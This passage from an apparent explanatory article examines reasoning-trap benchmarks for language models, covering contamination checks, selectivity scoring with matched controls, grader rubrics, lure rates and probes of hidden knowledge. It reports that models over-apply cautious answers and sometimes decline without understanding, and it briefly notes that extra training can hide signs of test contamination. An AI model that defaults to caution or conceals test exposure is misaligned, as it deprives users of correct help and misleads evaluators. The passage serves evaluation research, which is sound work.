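- The model finds the answers during the test, for example by searching the web.

Keeping the set private prevents only the first of these, and it also keeps outsiders from looking for faulty items. One compromise is to publish a sample of the questions along with a hash of the rest.

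The hardest problem for trap sets is probably that the traps themselves become familiar. After the car wash question became famous, a model could learn from its many imitations to answer "drive", and then pass new questions of the same type without considering where the car is. A matched control helps detect this habit, because the model would over-apply "drive" there. Angulo and colleagues suggest choosing a set of harmless changes before the test, such as new names, numbers or stories, and reporting scores on both the original and changed versions. Programs can easily generate new variants like these, but Qiu's results show that testing many variants of one scenario doesn't replace testing different scenarios.

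A text-completion check like the one in the riddle study can sometimes reveal that a model was trained on a question. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, and the model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them.

But short endings are easy to guess. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) ran the check on competition problems that were newer than all seven models in the study. When the models saw the first 80% of each problem, they completed 6.2% of the problems exactly, often because only a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" was left. When they saw 40% or 60%, they completed none exactly. Anand recommends showing at most 60% of the text, leaving at least 15 words for the model to complete, and running the same check on questions the model can't have seen.

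Many trap items are too short for a completion check. The car wash question has 18 words, and after the first 60% only "metres away. Should I walk or drive?" remains, which a model could easily guess. A question needs at least 38 words to leave 15 for the model to complete. The repaired key question, at 43 words, is just long enough. *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean exam questions, restricts its completion check to questions longer than 150 tokens for a similar reason.

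A clean result is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports experiments in which models were trained on test questions and then tested for signs of that training. A brief round of further training that rewards good answers was enough to hide most of the signs. Anand also found almost no distinctive recall in two models built on Qwen2.5-Math, even though the larger one's base model had completed more than half of MATH500.

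## Running the test and scoring it

Accuracy on the trap items alone can be misleading, because in everyday traps like the car wash, the correct answer is usually also the more cautious one, such as driving or fetching the key first. A model that always chose the cautious option could score 100% without noticing any of the requirements. The matched controls expose this habit, because the cautious option is wrong in them. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models can check claims about where a picture was taken, avoids raw accuracy for a similar reason. A model that answered "no" to everything would get every false claim right.

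### Selectivity

Li and colleagues score each trap item together with its control. Let p_A be how often a model picks the requirement-respecting answer when the requirement holds, and p_R how often it picks that answer when the requirement doesn't hold. *Selectivity* is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R

Suppose a model answers each version of the key question ten times. It sends you to your flatmate all ten times when you need a copy of the key, and four times when you need a hook. Then p_A is 1.0, p_R is 0.4 and the selectivity S is 0.6. A model that always sends you to the flatmate, always sends you straight to the shop or picks at random has a selectivity of 0, and a perfect model has a selectivity of 1.

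The two possible errors are over-application, which happens at rate p_R, and missing the requirement, which happens at rate 1 − p_A. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

½(p_A + (1 − p_R)) = (1 + S)/2

Subtracting this from p_A gives the amount by which accuracy on trap items alone overstates the paired score:

p_A − ½(1 + p_A − p_R) = ½(p_A + p_R − 1) = ½(p_R − (1 − p_A))

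A score on trap items alone therefore overstates the performance of any model that over-applies requirements more often than it misses them. On CORE-100, Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00 and a p_R of 0.18, which gives a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Its perfect score on the trap items is 0.09 higher than its balanced accuracy.

Selectivity gives the two errors equal weight, though one is often worse than the other. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card does little harm, but arriving at a car wash without the car wastes the trip. A tester should report p_A and p_R as well as S, so that readers can weigh the errors for themselves.

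### Results on CORE-100

Li and colleagues ran ten models on the 100 pairs in July 2026 and collected seven answers to each version. The last column covers only the 16 scenarios where an object must be present, like the car at the car wash.

| Model | p_A | p_R | S (95% interval) | p_A, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 0.85 |
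| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 (0.75–0.89) | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 (0.74–0.89) | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 (0.72–0.86) | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 (0.62–0.80) | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 (0.58–0.72) | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 (0.56–0.71) | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 (0.52–0.70) | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 (0.31–0.51) | 0.28 |
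| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | |

All ten models over-applied requirements more often than they missed them, so accuracy on the trap items overstated every model's performance by 4 to 11 points. Ranking the models by selectivity instead moves Claude Opus 4.6 from first to fourth, DeepSeek R1 from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 from seventh to ninth. The intervals for the top five models overlap, so their exact order is uncertain.

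The models' order also depends on the measure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates how well someone tells two cases apart from how readily they say yes (*Sensitivity or Criterion?*, 2026). It calls p_A the hit rate and p_R the false-alarm rate, and measures the ability to tell the cases apart as d′ = z(p_A) − z(p_R), where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A perfect p_A would make d′ infinite, so *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a standard correction that adds half a case to each count. With this correction, Claude Opus 4.6 has a d′ of about 3.5 on the 100 scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 3.4, although V4 Pro is ahead on selectivity. For a trap set, selectivity is easier to interpret and needs no correction.

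An average doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistake every time, so Li and colleagues also looked at its most common answer to each version of a scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 switched correctly in 81 scenarios and chose the cautious option both times in the other 19. Llama 4 Scout chose the cautious option both times in 39 scenarios and the tempting option both times in 19. Only one model gave the wrong answer to both versions, and it did so in only one scenario.

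The car wash problem persists in several models. Across all ten models, p_A was 0.73 when an object had to be present and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 made no errors on the other kinds, but chose correctly in only 47% of its answers about presence. In one scenario, the choice is whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on your car, and the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

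Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all the presence scenarios right. They had missed 19% and 9% of HOB's presence questions, respectively. Those were different questions with free-text answers, so the results don't show whether the wording or the format caused the difference.

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters, and the gap is far too small to be meaningful. The human score is also biased upward, because it comes from the same ratings used to select the scenarios. The four-of-five rule guarantees a p_A of at least 0.8 and a p_R of at most 0.2, so the raters' selectivity couldn't have been lower than 0.6, however people in general would have answered. Unlike the models, the raters could also give answers other than the two options.

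### Forced choice or free text

In CORE-100, the model must choose between two options and write the letter of its choice on the first line. A simple program reads the letter. At least 99.3% of each model's answers followed the format, and Li and colleagues excluded the rest.

This makes marking cheap and exact, but it hides what a model would say if it could answer freely. A model can't ask where the car is, for example, or suggest a third plan. Free text also shows whether a model noticed a problem before giving a bad answer. Wu and colleagues sort SaliTrap answers into five groups:

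- The model carries out the plan without mentioning the problem.
- It mentions the problem only after working with the numbers.
- It recognises the problem but helps with the plan anyway.
- It identifies the problem and declines for a sound reason.
- It declines without showing that it understood.

GLM-5.1 avoided 27.1% of the traps, about half as many as Claude Opus 4.7 (54.8%). But it carried out the plan without comment slightly less often (28.6% against 31.1%). GLM-5.1 much more often recognised the problem and still helped, which a score that only counts avoided traps would not show.

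Listing options can also make questions easier. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave six models the same 150 news questions with and without answer options. The models averaged 86.9% with five options and about 71% without, but comparisons between models gave much the same results in both formats. On environmental-science problems, Ran and colleagues saw models calculate a wrong value and pick the nearest option, sometimes after writing that the value wasn't listed. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) found that reasoning models scored substantially higher when they were shown the options before reasoning, and that adding "none of the above" reduced this advantage.

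Answer options probably reveal little in the car wash question, which already mentions walking and driving. They matter more for calculations. In the altered boat problem, a model given both 1.5 hours and 9 hours as options may recheck the problem for the condition that separates them, so it is safer to ask for the number without listing options.

The order of the options can also affect the score. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer between positions A and D on a large set of exam questions. When models answered directly, this changed the score by up to 3.6 points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 15.3 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. A chain of thought reduced the effect to 1.5 points for DeepSeek V4, but GPT-5.2's score still varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. The study describes models with a reasoning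 mode as nearly immune, but it tested only two DeepSeek models in that mode on the multiple-choice questions.

In CORE-100, the cautious option is A in 43 scenarios and B in 57, and the order is the same in both versions of a scenario. A model that always answered B would get 57% of the trap items right, but its selectivity would be 0. A weaker preference for one letter could still lower a model's selectivity. The tester could detect this by running every question in both orders, and could report how often the answer changes. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) treats the rate of changed answers as a separate measure from accuracy, because a model's answers can become less sensitive to order without becoming more accurate.

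### Grader models

Testers usually use a grader model to score large sets of free-text answers. HOB used Qwen3-32B. Two people marked 300 of the answers again without seeing the grader's verdicts. On average, they agreed with the grader 89.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 92.0% of the time. Agreement with the grader was lowest where the requirement had been removed, at 87% for one person and 75% for the other.

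Li and colleagues then tested how much the grader's instructions matter. They had GPT-5.4 mark 480 answers from CORE-100 under two rubrics. The parser had already extracted the chosen option from each answer, so the right mark was known. The neutral rubric contained only the question, the correct answer and the model's response. The other rubric described the requirement (for example, that a drive-through requires a vehicle) and named the tempting option, even for controls, where the requirement doesn't hold.

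With the neutral rubric, the grader agreed with the parser on all 480 answers. With the other rubric, it agreed on all 360 answers to versions where the requirement held, but on only 25 of the 120 answers to controls. It marked 95 of the 96 correct control answers as wrong.

This would ruin a measurement of selectivity. The true rate of over-application was 24 of those 120 answers, or 20%. The grader would have counted 119, or 99%, making models that often switched correctly look as if they almost never did.

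The audit is stricter than HOB's own procedure, which told the grader when the requirement had been removed. The neutral rubric's perfect result also has limits, because matching a chosen option to the official answer is much easier than judging a paragraph of advice.

The grader needs the official answer for the version it is marking, but telling it what the trap is meant to test can do harm. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small graders gave exam answers the same scores as the most expensive ones, provided they had a rubric. Nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer. People should check a sample of the grader's marks that includes equal numbers of controls and trap items.

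### Reasoning mode and the system prompt

CORE-100 used each provider's default reasoning setting, so its ranking compares the models as a developer would first encounter them, not at equal amounts of reasoning. DeepSeek R1, which ranked second, always reasons at length. A model that doesn't reason before responding has to put its answer letter on the first line, before writing any reasoning.

Turning on reasoning mode can help on one kind of trap and hurt on another. When Tang turned it on in BrainBench, GPT-5.4's score rose 26.7 points on questions about social intent and fell by the same amount on naive physics, though each change is only about four answers.

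Changing one setting can also change another. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable word, and Jo (2026) notes in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* that setting it through Anthropic's programming interface turns off extended thinking in Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tester who sets the temperature to make the models comparable may therefore switch off reasoning in one of them without realising.

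A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's question. CORE-100 left it empty, which is a sensible baseline, but most commercial products have one. Jo asked Sonnet 4.6 the car wash question under a ten-line system prompt that told it to work through the situation, task, action and result. The model correctly chose to drive in all 20 runs, and in all 100 runs of a repeat test. When the same instructions were part of the 60-line prompt for Jo's interview-coaching product, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

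The long prompt also included the instruction "lead with specifics". One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then explained that the car had to be at the car wash. This suggests that the order mattered, since the model gave its answer before working through the problem.

The experiment has no condition without a system prompt, so it doesn't show whether the long prompt made the model worse than usual. It also has no control question, so the perfect score may reflect a better grasp of the requirement or just a stronger preference for driving. The second possibility is worth checking because *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* found that system prompts changed how readily models refused more than how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones.

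### How many answers to collect

At a temperature of 0, a program always picks the most probable word, so repeated runs usually give the same answer, and a model that only slightly favours walking looks certain. For this reason, Jo's earlier study, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), used a temperature of 0.7 and 20 runs per condition.

The first few repeat runs reduce a score's uncertainty the most. Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 trap items correctly and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. Its expected score is 80%, with a standard error of 4.0 points after one run per item, 2.7 after seven and 2.5 after 100. After a few runs, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which items are in the set, and more runs can't reduce that.

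When two models answer the same questions, comparing their scores question by question gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. For a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of that difference at about 6 points when the tester compares only the two averages, 4 points when comparing question by question, and 1 to 2 points when also averaging many answers to each question.

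The error bars have to be calculated with each scenario as a unit. Li and colleagues redrew whole scenarios in a bootstrap, which recalculates the score on thousands of random redraws of the data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) redraws whole questions. But a bootstrap fails on a perfect score, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. Claude Opus 4.6 got all 100 trap items right, so every redraw also gives 100% and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval avoids this problem and gives 96% to 100%.

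A tester who runs the test several times can report either the average accuracy or the share of questions the model gets right every time. The second score is useful when a single failure matters, but it falls as the number of runs grows. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on any one run will get about 73% of questions right every time over three runs, and about 35% over ten.

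On HOB's 142 questions with an active requirement, models averaged 84.2% when each answer was scored separately and 69.3% when all ten answers to a question had to be correct. Qwen3-32B fell from 78.3% to 47.9%. Kimi K2.5 had the highest per-answer score (93.5%), but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score when all ten answers had to be correct (84.5%). On BrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 in reasoning mode fell only from 80.3% to 74.0%. The BrainBench figures probably come from three runs per question, and three correct answers are easier to get than ten, so the drops in the two studies aren't comparable.

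An all-runs score can also bring back the problem that selectivity solves. Li and colleagues report how many of CORE-100's 400 prompts each model answered correctly at least six times out of seven. But 300 of those prompts are trap items with or without an added clause, so a model that always chose the cautious option would score 75%. Li and colleagues say this measure preserves the ranking by balanced accuracy, but in their figures DeepSeek R1 drops from second to fifth. A better version would count a scenario only if the model reliably got both the trap item and its control right.

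### The lure rate

Selectivity measures whether a model's choice changes when the requirement changes. When a question has many possible wrong answers, as most calculations do, the tester can also measure the *lure rate*, the share of a model's errors that match the predicted wrong answer.

Here are invented results for two models on 100 trap items with numerical answers and their 100 matched controls:

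| | Traps correct | Lure answer | Other wrong answer | Lure rate | Controls correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 36 | 4 | 90% | 97 |
| Model B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 25% | 63 |

Both models solve 60 traps. Nearly all of Model A's wrong answers are the lure, and it rarely fails a control, so the trap probably caused most of its errors. Model B's wrong answers are scattered, and it does about as badly on the controls as on the traps, which suggests that it is generally weak at this kind of calculation. Improving its arithmetic would probably help it more than a warning about the trap.

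The results from Hagendorff and colleagues described earlier show the same contrast. On their questions, 84% of GPT-3-davinci-003's errors were the tempting answer, compared with 25% for the weaker GPT-3-curie. People's errors aren't always the lure either. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, gave 473 adults a new four-question reflection test. About 36% of the answers were correct, 41% were the lure and 23% were wrong in some other way, for a lure rate of about 64%.

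The lure has to be easy to recognise and different from the correct answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* therefore recommends writing unpuzzles with edits that give a simple question, such as how many lockers are open, a different answer. Weatherhead and colleagues used an answer key for each question, and had three models vote on responses the key couldn't classify.

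With only two options, every error is the lure, so the lure rate (the share of errors that are the lure) is always 100% and therefore uninformative. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) uses four options: the correct answer, the lure and two other wrong answers. Each question appears with its options in four orders. A model that picked among the wrong answers at random would choose the lure in a third of its errors, which serves as a baseline. Jev, the model tested, chose the lure on only 1% of questions. When there are so few errors, the number of lure answers is more informative than the rate, because a model with a single error can only have a lure rate of 0% or 100%.

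A high lure rate can also come from missing knowledge, as in the earlier example of mixing alcohol and water.

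## Testing whether the model knew the right answer

A model that gives the lure answer may lack the fact that decides the question, or it may have the fact and not use it. Teaching it more facts could help in the first case but probably not in the second. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to decide what counts as having the right answer, and there are at least four possibilities.

Suppose you ask a model about copying the key that your flatmate has, and it sends you straight to the hardware shop.

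| The model had the answer in the sense that... | Test | What a positive result shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| It states the decisive fact when asked | Ask whether a shop needs the original key to cut a copy | The model has the fact | That it would think of the fact unprompted |
| It solves the same logic in another story | Ask about engraving the watch at Mum's | The model can do this kind of reasoning | That it knows what a key shop needs |
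| It produces the answer some of the time | Run the question many times and read the chains of thought | The answer is among those the model can write | That the answer was more than a guess or a passing idea |
| Its internal states encode the answer | Train a simple classifier on the numbers inside the model | The information is there | That the model uses it |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so a claim that it "knew" the answer should name the test.

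### Asking for the fact

A model that tends to say yes would pass the test about the original key without knowing anything about keys. The tester should also ask a similar question whose answer is no, such as whether the shop needs the original key to sell you a hook. The tester should ask each question in a new conversation, because a model that has just told you to go straight to the shop may answer the next question in a way that supports that advice.

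A broader version of the test asks the model to check a question instead of answering it. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) uses FaultyScience, a set of more than 15,000 questions that contain a mistake, a contradiction or a gap. About 100 students supplied the questions, mostly on scientific subjects. The test used 1,000 questions that two annotators had independently judged unsolvable.

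In one example, a pile of cards contains 543 clubs. Jake takes 561 of them and returns 111, and the question is how many clubs are now in the pile. GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 = 93. When asked whether the question had a problem, it answered that Jake couldn't hold more clubs than there were.

The researchers gave the questions to four models in three ways: asking for an answer, asking for an answer with a hint that the model should explain anything that prevented one, and asking whether the question had a problem. The table shows how often each model recognised the fault.

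| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with hint | Asked to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The know-act gap is the difference between a model's scores on checking and answering, which is 84 points for Qwen2.5-72B. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

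They are also hard to interpret for the old ones, because all 1,000 questions were faulty. As with the word problems that had no intact versions, a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Ahn and colleagues used sound questions from two other test sets, but not with the checking prompt.

The researchers report one result that makes false alarms a real concern. A model they retrained to choose between checking and answering began in checking mode on 54% of the faulty questions, but also on 32% of the sound questions from one set and 20% from the other. It usually still answered the sound ones. The models that weren't retrained may have behaved quite differently, and finding out would require giving them the checking prompt with sound questions.

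The marking may also widen the gap. Under the ordinary prompt, a response passed only if it recognised the fault in the question and did not answer a corrected version of it, whereas the checking prompt only required the model to judge the question. A model that wrote "93, but Jake can't have taken more clubs than there were" would therefore fail under the ordinary prompt and presumably pass under the checking prompt, although it identified the same fault both times.

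Some of the gap is probably real. Ahn and colleagues read 646 pairs of responses in which GPT-4 had found the fault when checking the question but not when answering it. In about 35% of the pairs, it had gone ahead with the arithmetic, as with the cards. In about 25%, it had answered the part of the question that made sense. For example, one question about what enthalpy has to do with metalworking included the false claim that quenching a metal is the same as tempering it. GPT-4 explained enthalpy but didn't correct the claim. This is a less serious failure than answering that there were 93 clubs in the pile.

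### Trying another story

Asking a model for a fact also reveals which fact matters. A context-shifted item avoids this. If the model's answer includes fetching the watch before going to the engraver, the model identified this requirement without a hint. The results from the nine models that solved more of the football-fan kind of puzzle than of the unpuzzles are evidence of this kind.

The new story doesn't test whether the model has the facts needed for the old one. The model might have learned that a shop can cut a key from a photograph, in which case it would answer the watch question correctly and still get the key question wrong. The tester therefore needs both the direct question and the new story. One new story is also too few, because a model that picks between two options at random will get it right half the time. Several stories with controls would be much better evidence.

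Failure on the new story is harder to interpret. The model may be unable to do the reasoning, or replacing the key with a watch may have introduced a new difficulty.

### Looking for the answer in repeated runs

If a model sends you to your flatmate in two runs out of ten, it can at least produce the right answer. But one right answer in ten runs is almost no evidence that the model knew it, because with only two options, a model choosing at random would get at least one 99.9% of the time. The tester has to compare the rate with the one on the matched control, as selectivity does.

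An occasional right answer is more informative when the question has many possible answers, although it can still be luck. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on about 1,700 factual questions each, such as who wrote a book or who a person is married to. When the models always took the most probable next word, they answered 21% of the questions correctly on average. The researchers then randomly sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and at least one was right for 44% of the questions.

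The models may have known fewer than 44% of the answers, because a model that names enough plausible record labels will eventually name the right one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that guessing may explain some of these successes.

### When a model doesn't follow its own calculation

The right answer can also appear in a model's chain of thought and then disappear. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied something similar with Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024. The model had 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from several coloured buttons, each of which gave random rewards around its own hidden average. The tempting heuristic is to keep pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far, which fails when a better one is still untried.

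Games of this kind are called multi-armed bandits, after slot machines. The researchers told the model to use a standard method for them, UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives every button a score. In the version that Gemma wrote out, the score is

average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the model has pressed that button. The square root is a bonus for buttons that the model has hardly tried. For an untried button n is zero and the score counts as infinite, so the method tries everything once before it repeats anything.

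At each step, the model had to write out the method, calculate the scores and choose a button. Schmied and colleagues counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest score to the same button as the true calculation did. They found that 87% were correct, or 89% according to the paper's appendix. Yet they report that the model pressed the highest-scoring button only 21% of the time after a correct calculation, and that 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

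The last two figures may instead be shares of all presses. The paper's introduction gives 64% as the share of correct calculations that led to the best tried button, which is closer to 58 out of 87 (67%) than to 58%. Either way, most correct calculations led to the wrong button.

A printed response shows how this can happen. The model had pressed only blue and green. It scored blue at 1.17, green at 1.47 and the other buttons at infinity. Then it wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green.

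So the model misread its own list, rather than deciding to try a new button and then failing to do so. The finite scores are also wrong, since its formula gives about 1.58 for blue and 1.62 for green. The calculation would still count as correct because the untried buttons rank highest.

All the presses in the 58% must have happened while at least one button was untried, because once the model has tried them all, the best tried button is the best button and pressing it counts as right. So in these cases the model only had to know that an untried button comes first, which is a very easy calculation. That makes the 87% weaker evidence of skill than it looks, and the failure to act more striking. In a separate experiment, the researchers had the model try every button once at the start, and it then did nearly as well as UCB, so its trouble was mostly with buttons it hadn't tried.

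### Right answers that the model abandons

Reasoning models can abandon a correct answer that they have properly worked out. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examines 80 randomly chosen cases in which R1-32B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek R1, went from a right answer to a wrong one on AIME problems when it was allowed more tokens for reasoning. In 54 of the 80, the model explicitly abandoned the correct answer. On one counting problem, it correctly found 220 within 4,000 tokens. With 8,000 tokens, it wrote that it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198.

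The 54 cases show that a model can reach a correct solution and still give a wrong final answer. They don't show that longer reasoning did harm overall, because the sample contains only changes for the worse, and the same habit of checking may have corrected other answers.

To find such cases, a tester can interrupt the chain of thought after each paragraph and make the model answer immediately. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses trial answers like these to find the earliest step at which the model's answer matches its final one. In the five models it covers, between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. For a trap item, the tester would instead look for the earliest step with the *correct* answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) similarly tracks correctness along the chain to see what happens when models reason for longer than they needed to.

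Using a grader model takes fewer resources. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), GPT-5 reads the whole chain of thought and sorts each error into one of four categories. One category is for chains that reach the correct answer at some point but don't commit to it. This method suits mathematics problems, where a model is unlikely to write the right number by accident. It would work badly on the car wash question, because almost any chain of thought about it will mention driving. For that question, the grader should look for a passage that concludes you should drive, not one that only considers it.

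*Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that wrong reasoning chains contain more unproductive self-reflection than correct ones of similar length. This self-reflection may cause the errors, but a hard problem could also cause both. A tester could separate these explanations by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

A model may state an answer clearly without having settled on it. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that models sometimes discard correct answers the user has given them and start reasoning again. A correct answer partway through the reasoning is good evidence that the model could reach it, but much weaker evidence that the model could tell it was right.

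### Reading a model's internal states

None of these tests can detect an answer that the model never writes. For that, researchers look inside the model.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. These lists are called hidden states. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read one piece of information from them. To build a probe for problems like the key question, a tester could collect hidden states for several hundred errands and label each errand by whether an object has to be there. A computer then finds weights w and a constant b for which

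p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 when the object has to be there and close to 0 when it doesn't. Here h is the hidden state, and w·h means multiplying each of its numbers by a weight and adding up the results. The tester then tries the probe on new errands. If it classifies them well, the hidden states contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

Gekhman and colleagues used probes to compare what their three models could recognise with what they could write. They gave a model a question together with a proposed answer, and the probe predicted from the hidden state whether the answer was correct. They trained each probe on separate questions that the model could answer.

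One question in the test asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58, so "BMW" works like a lure answer. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
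| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |

The researchers measure knowledge by pairing every correct answer with every wrong one and counting the pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. The model's own probabilities rank three of the eight pairs correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly. The researchers also ask the model whether each answer is true and use the probability of "True" as a score, which ranks five pairs correctly.

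Across all the questions, the probe beat every output-based measure for all three models. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

In the most surprising cases, the right answer never appeared in 1,000 samples. The researchers added it to the list themselves, and the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions. The figure is 7.2% if the model must also give that answer a probability below 1%. Luck can explain few of these cases when the list is long. The published totals imply more than 200 different wrong answers for each question about a spouse, so a random ranking would rarely put the right name first.

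But the model had to be given the name first. The probe shows that the model's hidden states change in a useful way when it reads the right answer, which is closer to recognising a name than to recalling it. People do the same when they can't think of a word but know it as soon as they hear it. The probe also ranked a correct answer first for only 32% of the questions, even though the right answer was always on the list.

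The questions were factual, and the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study gives no direct evidence about traps in which the model knows all the facts but fails to connect them.

### Why 98.2% minus 45.1% isn't a gap

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim about hidden knowledge. The medical study tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient messages and notes, 144 of which described a hazard that required action. In its written advice, the model detected 65 of the 144 (45.1%), while a linear probe on its hidden states reached an AUROC of 98.2%. The researchers subtract the first figure from the second and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

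AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. It measures only the ranking, whereas the 45.1% is the share of hazards that led to an alarm, which also depends on how readily the model raises alarms.

Suppose three hazardous messages score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and three harmless ones score 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. Every hazardous message scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC is 100%. If the alarm goes off only above 0.5, it detects none of the hazards. Subtracting the detection rate from the AUROC would give a gap of 100 points, although the only fault is a badly chosen threshold.

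Gekhman and colleagues avoid this mistake by using the same pair-counting measure for the probe and for the model's output. For the medical data, one could set the probe's threshold so that it raises as many false alarms as the model did (40 of the 256 harmless cases) and then compare how many hazards each detects. One could also compare accuracy. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly and the model 70% (281 of 400), a gap of 26 points, though calling every case harmless would score 64%.

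Part of the remaining gap comes from how the researchers scored the model's advice. Their program looked for phrases such as "call your doctor". But the prompt had told the model that it was helping a care coordinator, so the model often recommended contacting the *patient's* healthcare provider, which the program missed. With a refined version of the program, the researchers found that the model had detected 72.9% of the hazards. By their calculation, this cuts the gap from 53 points to 25.

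### Information that the model may not use

A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model's knowledge. In the medical study, physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that simply labelled every physician-written case hazardous and every patient message harmless would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe did much better, so it must have detected something else too, but some of its success may come from differences in style. Training and testing it only on the physician-written cases would remove this problem.

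The results from the model's first layer are another reason for caution. A probe there already had an AUROC of 96%, though the model had barely processed the text by that point. The researchers averaged the hidden states over the whole message, so the probe was probably responding largely to which words the message contained, and words like "overdose" distinguish many hazardous messages from harmless ones. A model has to represent the words it reads, so a probe may find a pattern in them that the model never uses.

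In other words, the probe learns from the labels which differences matter. The model doesn't have those labels when it answers.

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing its hidden states and seeing whether the answer changes. Basu and colleagues took the average difference between the states for hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed, and added it to the model's hidden states while it was writing. At standard strength, this corrected 5 of the 79 missed hazards but spoiled 5 of the 65 correct detections. A random change of the same size corrected 7 and spoiled 7. At ten times the strength, the targeted change corrected 19 and spoiled only 4, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they could compare it with a random one.

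This is some evidence that the model's answers depend on this direction in its hidden states. The evidence would be stronger if the counts included harmless messages. A change that made the model more likely to flag any message as hazardous would also correct missed hazards, but it would cause more false alarms.

In a further test, the researchers found 3,695 internal features associated with hazards. Fixing the top 20 at levels typical of detected hazards changed none of the outcomes. This doesn't prove that the model ignores these features, because later layers may hold the same information and cancel out the change. But it does show that a feature can predict the right answer without controlling what the model writes.

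### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, and Gekhman and colleagues suggest that language models may have a similar gap. Applied to reasoning traps, the argument goes like this:

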